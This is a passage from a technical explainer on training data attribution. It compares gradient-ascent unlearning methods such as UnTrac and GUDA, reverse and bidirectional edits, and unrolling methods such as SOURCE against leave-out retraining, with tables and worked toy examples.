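A gradient-ascent edit can still rank datasets correctly if it overshoots each dataset's effect by the same factor and does the same amount of damage to the model each time. The ranking fails when the damage differs between datasets by more than their scaled effects do.

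### Ascent on one dataset at a time

In 2024, Isonuma and Titov turned this idea into a method called UnTrac. They run gradient ascent on one training dataset $Z$ and measure how much the loss rises on a test set $Z'$, such as a collection of toxic sentences:

$$I(Z', Z) = \sum_j \big[L(z'_j, \theta_T) - L(z'_j, \theta_0)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the trained model and $\theta_T$ is the model after $T$ ascent steps. The procedure then restarts from $\theta_0$ for the next dataset.

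The results were checked by retraining the model without each dataset in turn, keeping the number of training steps the same. Letting the runs get shorter instead made large datasets look more influential, simply because removing them left less training.

Gradient ascent might destroy a whole style of answering. For example, a model that unlearns one task with numerical answers might stop giving numbers to any question, which would make an irrelevant task look influential. Isonuma and Titov tested this on a 3-billion-weight language model fine-tuned on four small tasks. The test questions asked for the next number, written as a numeral. The table gives the influence of each task, rescaled so that only the relative sizes are meaningful.

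| Training task | Form of answer | Retraining | UnTrac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | Numeral | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| Next number | Word | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| Length of a word | Numeral | −1.06 | −0.57 |
| Length of a word | Word | −0.89 | −1.21 |

UnTrac ranks the two relevant tasks highest, as retraining does. It reverses the order of the two irrelevant ones, giving more influence to the task with numerical answers. The same reversal occurred with a second set of four tasks, so the form of the answer probably biased UnTrac's ranking slightly.

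For the harder test, Isonuma and Titov pretrained a language model with 125 million weights on eight datasets, including Wikipedia, books and news. They measured the model's loss on toxic sentences (ToxiGen), sentences with gender stereotypes (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). The table shows the correlation with retraining for UnTrac and the best of five established methods on each test.

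| Sizes of training datasets | Test set | UnTrac | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | ToxiGen | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Equal | WinoBias | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Equal | TruthfulQA | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Unequal | ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Unequal | WinoBias | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unequal | TruthfulQA | 0.25 | 0.08 |

UnTrac does best in four of the six comparisons, and no other method does as well across all six. But a correlation of 0.42 accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Isonuma and Titov also chose the learning rate and other settings based on results on ToxiGen, so UnTrac's scores there probably overstate how well it works. The other two test sets are fairer because the same settings were reused there.

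With only eight datasets, a single correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Isonuma and Titov therefore split each test set into 4 to 13 parts and averaged the correlations. This reduces noise from the choice of test sentences but not from retraining, because every part relies on the same retrained models.

The choice of optimizer mattered more than the choice of method. On ToxiGen, the correlation was −0.15 with plain gradient ascent and 0.42 with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If the gradients for one dataset are a hundredth the size of those for another, plain ascent moves the model a hundredth as far, while Adam moves it about equally far for both. Plain ascent therefore ranks datasets partly by how badly the model still fits them. It might do better with tuning, because Isonuma and Titov used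 the same learning rate for every optimizer and plain ascent usually needs a much higher one.

Long edits also ranked the datasets better than short ones. The main experiment took 10,000 ascent steps per dataset, a quarter as many as the original training, and produced a better ranking than a single step did. The edited models were almost certainly much worse than any retrained model, but they still contained some information about the order of the datasets' influence.

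### Leaving out a class of images

The image-generation study by Murata and colleagues compares rankings from unlearning with leave-group-out retraining on 2,048 generated images. Their models are diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a corrupted picture and generate images by removing noise step by step. For a generated image $x$ and a class $k$ of training images, the influence is

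$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta) - \mathrm{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k})$$

The ELBO (evidence lower bound) is a lower bound on the log-probability a model assigns to an image. The model $\theta_{-k}$ is either retrained without the class or edited to forget it. To keep the amount of training equal, the original model's training skipped one randomly chosen class in each pass through the data.

The edit in their method, GUDA, isn't gradient ascent. It takes a noisy picture $x_t$ made from a forgotten image and works out which retained images $x_r$ could have produced the same noisy picture. It then trains the model to predict the noise that those images would imply:

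$$\bar\varepsilon(x_t) = \sum_r w_r\, \frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_r}{\sigma_t}$$

The constants $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much image and how much noise the picture contains. The weight $w_r$ is larger for retained images closer to this noisy picture. Training on a noisy car thus teaches the model to draw the trucks and ships that most resemble it. A second term keeps the model's predictions on retained images as they were.

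The full form of this objective is equivalent to training on the retain set alone. The practical version uses only the ten nearest images and omits a correction for how often each noisy image would occur. Unlike gradient ascent, it still gives the edit a target that comes from the retained data.

On CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues counted how often each method's most influential class matched the one found by retraining. Random guessing would match 10% of the time.

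| Method | Same top class | Correlation of full ranking | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.265 | 2:02 |
| GUDA with another forget loss (ESD) | 61.9% | 0.241 | 1:33 |
| DAS, based on gradients | 71.6% | 0.267 | 35:24 |
| Similarity of images | 66.2% | 0.246 | Under 0:01 |
| D-TRAK, based on gradients | 60.9% | 0.258 | 30:30 |
| Retraining | – | – | 207:47 |

GUDA is about 100 times as fast as retraining because each edit takes 20 passes through the data instead of 2,400. It is only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than DAS, a difference about the size of the sampling error in either figure. Comparing images by appearance takes less than a minute and comes within 7 points of GUDA's accuracy.

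The 11-point gap between the two forget losses is more informative, because the rest of the method stayed nearly the same. The ESD loss steers the model away from the forgotten class instead of towards particular retained images. The ranking therefore depends on how the edit forgets as well as on how closely the edited model resembles the reference.

GUDA ranks the classes below the top one poorly. A method that found the top class 72.7% of the time and ordered the other nine at random would have a correlation of about 0.19, so most of GUDA's 0.265 comes from identifying the top class. Some of the disagreement lower down may come from the reference models, because Murata and colleagues trained only one for each class, and a second set might rank the minor classes differently.

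Even the top class depends on how influence is measured. Two scores of the same retrained models, one using the ELBO and the other a direct estimate of log-probability, agreed on the top class for only 68.3% of images. With the log-probability score as the target, GUDA's agreement fell to 64.5%, and DAS's was 63.9%.

Murata and colleagues also fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 60 artistic styles and ranked 16 of them. GUDA's top style matched the one found by retraining for 45.6% of images, compared with 33.8% for similarity. GUDA was only about five times as fast as retraining here, because retraining also required only fine-tuning.

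### Editing the model on its own output

Running gradient ascent on each training dataset separately takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of them. The reverse method edits the model on its own output, or on a test set, and measures how the loss changes on each training dataset. It can rank 1,000 datasets by their influence on one output with one edit instead of 1,000. The forward method, which runs ascent on the training dataset, is more efficient for ranking one dataset's influence on 1,000 outputs, because it needs only one edit while the reverse method needs 1,000.

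The justification is a symmetry between the effects of two ascent steps. Let $g_a$ be the gradient for a training example and $g_q$ the gradient for the output in question. A small ascent step on the example, with step size $\eta$, changes the output's loss by about $\eta\, g_q^\top g_a$. A step of the same size on the output changes the example's loss by the same amount, because the inner product is symmetric.

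The next terms in the expansion break the symmetry:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forward:}\quad \Delta L_q &\approx \eta\, g_q^\top g_a + \tfrac12 \eta^2\, g_a^\top H_q\, g_a \\
\text{reverse:}\quad \Delta L_a &\approx \eta\, g_a^\top g_q + \tfrac12 \eta^2\, g_q^\top H_a\, g_q
\end{aligned}$$

In the reverse method, the extra term contains $H_a$, the curvature of the loss on the training example. If the loss is sharply curved, the example can look influential just because any change to the weights quickly makes the model worse on it.

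This can reverse a ranking, for example in a one-weight model that predicts $wx$ and has half the squared error as its loss. Suppose that at the current weight, the model's prediction is 2 too high for example $a$, which has input 1; 0.5 too high for example $b$, which has input 3; and 1 too high for the output, which has input 1. The gradients for $a$ and $b$ are 2 and 1.5, but the curvatures are 1 and 9.

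| Learning rate | Method | Influence of $a$ | Influence of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Forward | 0.220 | 0.161 |
| 0.1 | Reverse | 0.205 | 0.195 |
| 0.5 | Forward | 1.500 | 1.031 |
| 0.5 | Reverse | 1.125 | 1.875 |

With a learning rate of 0.1 both methods put $a$ first. With 0.5, the reverse method puts $b$ first.

Isonuma and Titov saw this kind of failure in their pretrained model. Their reverse method, UnTrac-Inv, worked well with five steps on large batches. On the equal-sized datasets, it correlated better with retraining than forward ascent did for WinoBias (0.81 against 0.74) and TruthfulQA (0.58 against 0.31). For ToxiGen, its correlation fell as the edit ran longer and was poor throughout with a batch size of one. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut the ToxiGen correlation from 0.38 to 0.03, while forward ascent's was still 0.33.

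Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make two edited versions of a model, one by taking ten gradient-ascent steps on a generated text and the other by taking ten descent steps on the same text. They then rank training passages by the absolute difference in loss between the two versions. They suggest that ascent and descent capture complementary signals.

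The expansion gives a simpler reason this might help. If the two edits move the weights by equal and opposite amounts, their curvature terms are the same and cancel when we subtract. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.5, the differences are 2.0 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$, which restores the correct order. After several steps the two paths are no longer exact opposites, so the cancellation is only partial.

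Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small language models they had trained on Wikipedia abstracts or old books. For their main score, they took one more training step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. For the top three Wikipedia passages, the change was 101% when they ranked by both ascent and descent, 83% with ascent alone and 23% with descent alone. A keyword search did better than any of these at finding the single top passage.

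That score measures how the finished model responds to more training, not what would have happened without the passages. Berdoz and colleagues also tested the latter by deleting the top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retraining. The loss on the generated text rose more when they deleted the passages chosen by their method than when they deleted those chosen by three rival methods. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers only four generated texts.

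In the art-style experiment, Murata and colleagues tried an earlier reverse method that unlearns each generated image with 100 gradient-ascent steps. It agreed with retraining on the most influential style for 4.7% of images, below the 6.3% expected from guessing. The test may be unfair because the method was designed to find individual images, and Murata and colleagues had to add up its scores within each style. The method took 158 hours, more than three times as long as retraining, because each of the 320 images needed its own edit.

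### When only the finished model is available

People who download a published model have its weights but usually can't repeat its training. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* distinguishes this case from two easier ones, in which a researcher can rerun the training algorithm or has checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The paper argues that researchers who have only the final model should measure how sensitive it is to a training example, instead of how much the example contributed to its training.

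Averaged over random seeds $\xi$, the further-training comparison described earlier gives example $i$ the score

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[B(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D_{-i}, \xi)) - B(\theta^f + \Delta\theta(D, \xi))\big]$$

Here $\theta^f$ is the finished weights, $B$ is the behaviour of interest, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights from further training. The second term removes the effect of further training itself, like the control run that made leave-one-out results more predictable in the small-network experiments.

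A training example can have zero sensitivity and still contribute to a prediction. In the two-weight model that fits both of its examples exactly, further training with or without the forget example changes nothing, so the sensitivity is zero. But retraining from zero without that example lowers the prediction for it from 3 to 1.

The standard explains the methods that use only gradients. If further training is short, its effect is close to the inner product of two gradients, which a single small ascent step also measures. Including the curvature gives an influence function, without requiring the loss to be convex or training to have reached a minimum.

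The researchers compared eight such methods with further training, averaged over 100 seeds. On tabular data, such as credit records, the inner product often matched further training well at first but less well as it continued. Influence functions did better over longer training but never matched as closely as the inner product did at its best. For an image classifier and a language model, every method matched poorly. Averaging over more seeds helped, and most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20.

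So gradients at the finished weights rank training data only weakly for neural networks, even though ranking is the task they are most plausibly suited to. These tests removed one example at a time, and whole datasets may be easier to rank because their effects are larger relative to the noise.

### Following an example through the training record

A developer who has kept checkpoints can estimate contribution without retraining. Unrolled differentiation gives an example a weight of $1 + \epsilon$ in the loss and follows a small change in $\epsilon$ through every training step. If the example appears $\delta_k$ times in batch $k$ of size $B$, the effect on the final weights is

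$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_k \frac{\eta_k}{B}\,\delta_k\,(I - \eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I - \eta_{k+1}H_{k+1})\,g_k$$

Each gradient $g_k$ moves the weights, and the curvature $H$ at later steps modifies that movement, as in the corrections that Qiao and colleagues calculate. The calculation uses the order of training and the gradients computed during training, and a gradient-ascent edit has neither.

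Unrolling still relies on a derivative, so it can undershoot for the same reason as an influence function. In the earlier one-weight regression, two training steps gave a weight of 2.66 with all three points and 0.54 without the third. Unrolling predicts 1.18 for the weight without the third point, which is the right direction but only 70% of the actual change.

The exact calculation needs the weights from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (2024), divide training into a few segments and treat the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. Their method, SOURCE, then needs only a handful of checkpoints. In a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, it multiplies the gradient in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ by

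$$F(\sigma) = \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K \sigma}}{\sigma}$$

In directions of high curvature, this is close to $1/\sigma$, as in an influence function. In directions of low curvature, it is close to $\eta K$, because training stops long before the weights reach the minimum along them.

The two examples from the discussion of influence specifications show what this does to a ranking. Example $a$ had a gradient of 1 in a direction with curvature 1, and example $b$ had a gradient of 0.1 in a direction with curvature 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, their effects are:

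| Calculation | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| One ascent step | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Segment of 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Segment of 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| Influence function | 1.00 | 10.00 |

After 100 steps the examples are almost tied, and after 1,000 $b$ is well ahead. The correct order therefore depends on how long training lasted, which can't be determined from the finished weights and gradients.

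SOURCE also handles training that happens in stages. It multiplies the effect of data from an early stage by $e^{-\eta K\sigma}$ for each later stage. After a later stage of 100 steps with the same learning rate, about 90% of the effect would remain along the flat direction and almost none along the curved one.

In experiments on regression, image classification and text classification, SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages. An earlier version of the paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), states that SOURCE requires as much computation as an influence function, multiplied by the number of checkpoints. The largest model in its experiments had 120 million weights, so the results give little evidence about whether the approximation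 holds for models thousands of times larger.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, apply the same reasoning to whole stages of training, estimating how a model would behave if the updates from one stage, such as a round of fine-tuning, had not happened. Their estimate also accounts for momentum (the running average of past gradients that many optimizers keep), weight decay and changes in the learning rate. After calculating a stage's effect on the weights, they can estimate its effect on any output with one inner product. They report that the method identified the stages where image and text classifiers had picked up misleading cues.

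The estimate adds up the effects of skipping each step on its own, and this sum can be far from the effect of skipping them all. In the two-step regression, skipping either step alone lowers the final weight by 0.76, for a total of 1.52, but skipping both lowers it by 2.66. In a long run that has nearly converged, skipping any single step makes almost no difference because the other steps make up for it. The estimates might still rank the stages correctly, but their sizes need to be checked against retraining.

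### Memorization in an ordinary training run

Ordinary training can also supply a comparison group, because at any moment there is text that the model has not yet read. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use this to estimate how much training on a passage raises the model's probability for that same passage. Let $Y_c(x; g)$ be the log-probability of passage $x$ at checkpoint $c$ if the model trains on it at step $g$, and $Y_c(x; \infty)$ the log-probability if it never does. Their estimand is an average over the passages that the model actually read at step $g$:

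$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty) \mid G(x) = g\big]$$

where $G(x)$ is the step at which the model read $x$. Nobody can observe $Y_c(x;\infty)$ for these passages, so Lesci and colleagues use difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They take the improvement on the passages since just before the model read them, and subtract the improvement over the same period on validation passages that it never read.

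Suppose the average log-probability of a batch is −5,000 just before training on it and −4,900 at a later checkpoint. Meanwhile, the average for validation passages rises from −5,020 to −4,950. The batch improved by 100 and the validation passages by 70, so the estimated effect of training on the batch is 30. Comparing only the final values would give 50, which includes a gap of 20 that existed before training on the batch.

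The estimate depends on two assumptions:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on them, the passages would have improved by the same average amount as the validation passages.
- **No anticipation.** Training on a passage has no effect before it happens.

Random shuffling makes parallel trends plausible because each batch is then a random sample of text. The assumption would be much harder to defend for the 20 pairs about Carmen Montenegro. A model that learns from the other invented authors would improve on her pairs differently than on ordinary validation text, so the method would need to compare her pairs with held-out questions about similar authors.

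Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of published language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and checkpoints from throughout training. They measured about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 validation passages at 96 checkpoints, and did not need to retrain any models.

Larger models memorized more and kept it for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorization. The immediate effect of training on a batch was strongest early in training and broadly followed the learning rate. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many early batches was no longer statistically detectable, while the last batches had the strongest effects. The pattern was similar enough across sizes that results from the model with 410 million weights predicted much of it in the one with 12 billion.

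This suggests that a retrained reference would have nearly the same average loss as the original model on a random batch from early in training. An ascent edit that clearly raises that loss would have gone too far. The average can still hide a few passages that the model remembers well, and the method can't identify them because it estimates effects only for groups.

It also measures only how training on a batch changed the model's predictions of that same batch. A dataset that the model can no longer reproduce word for word may still have made it more toxic, so a ranking by memorization could differ from the one Isonuma and Titov wanted.
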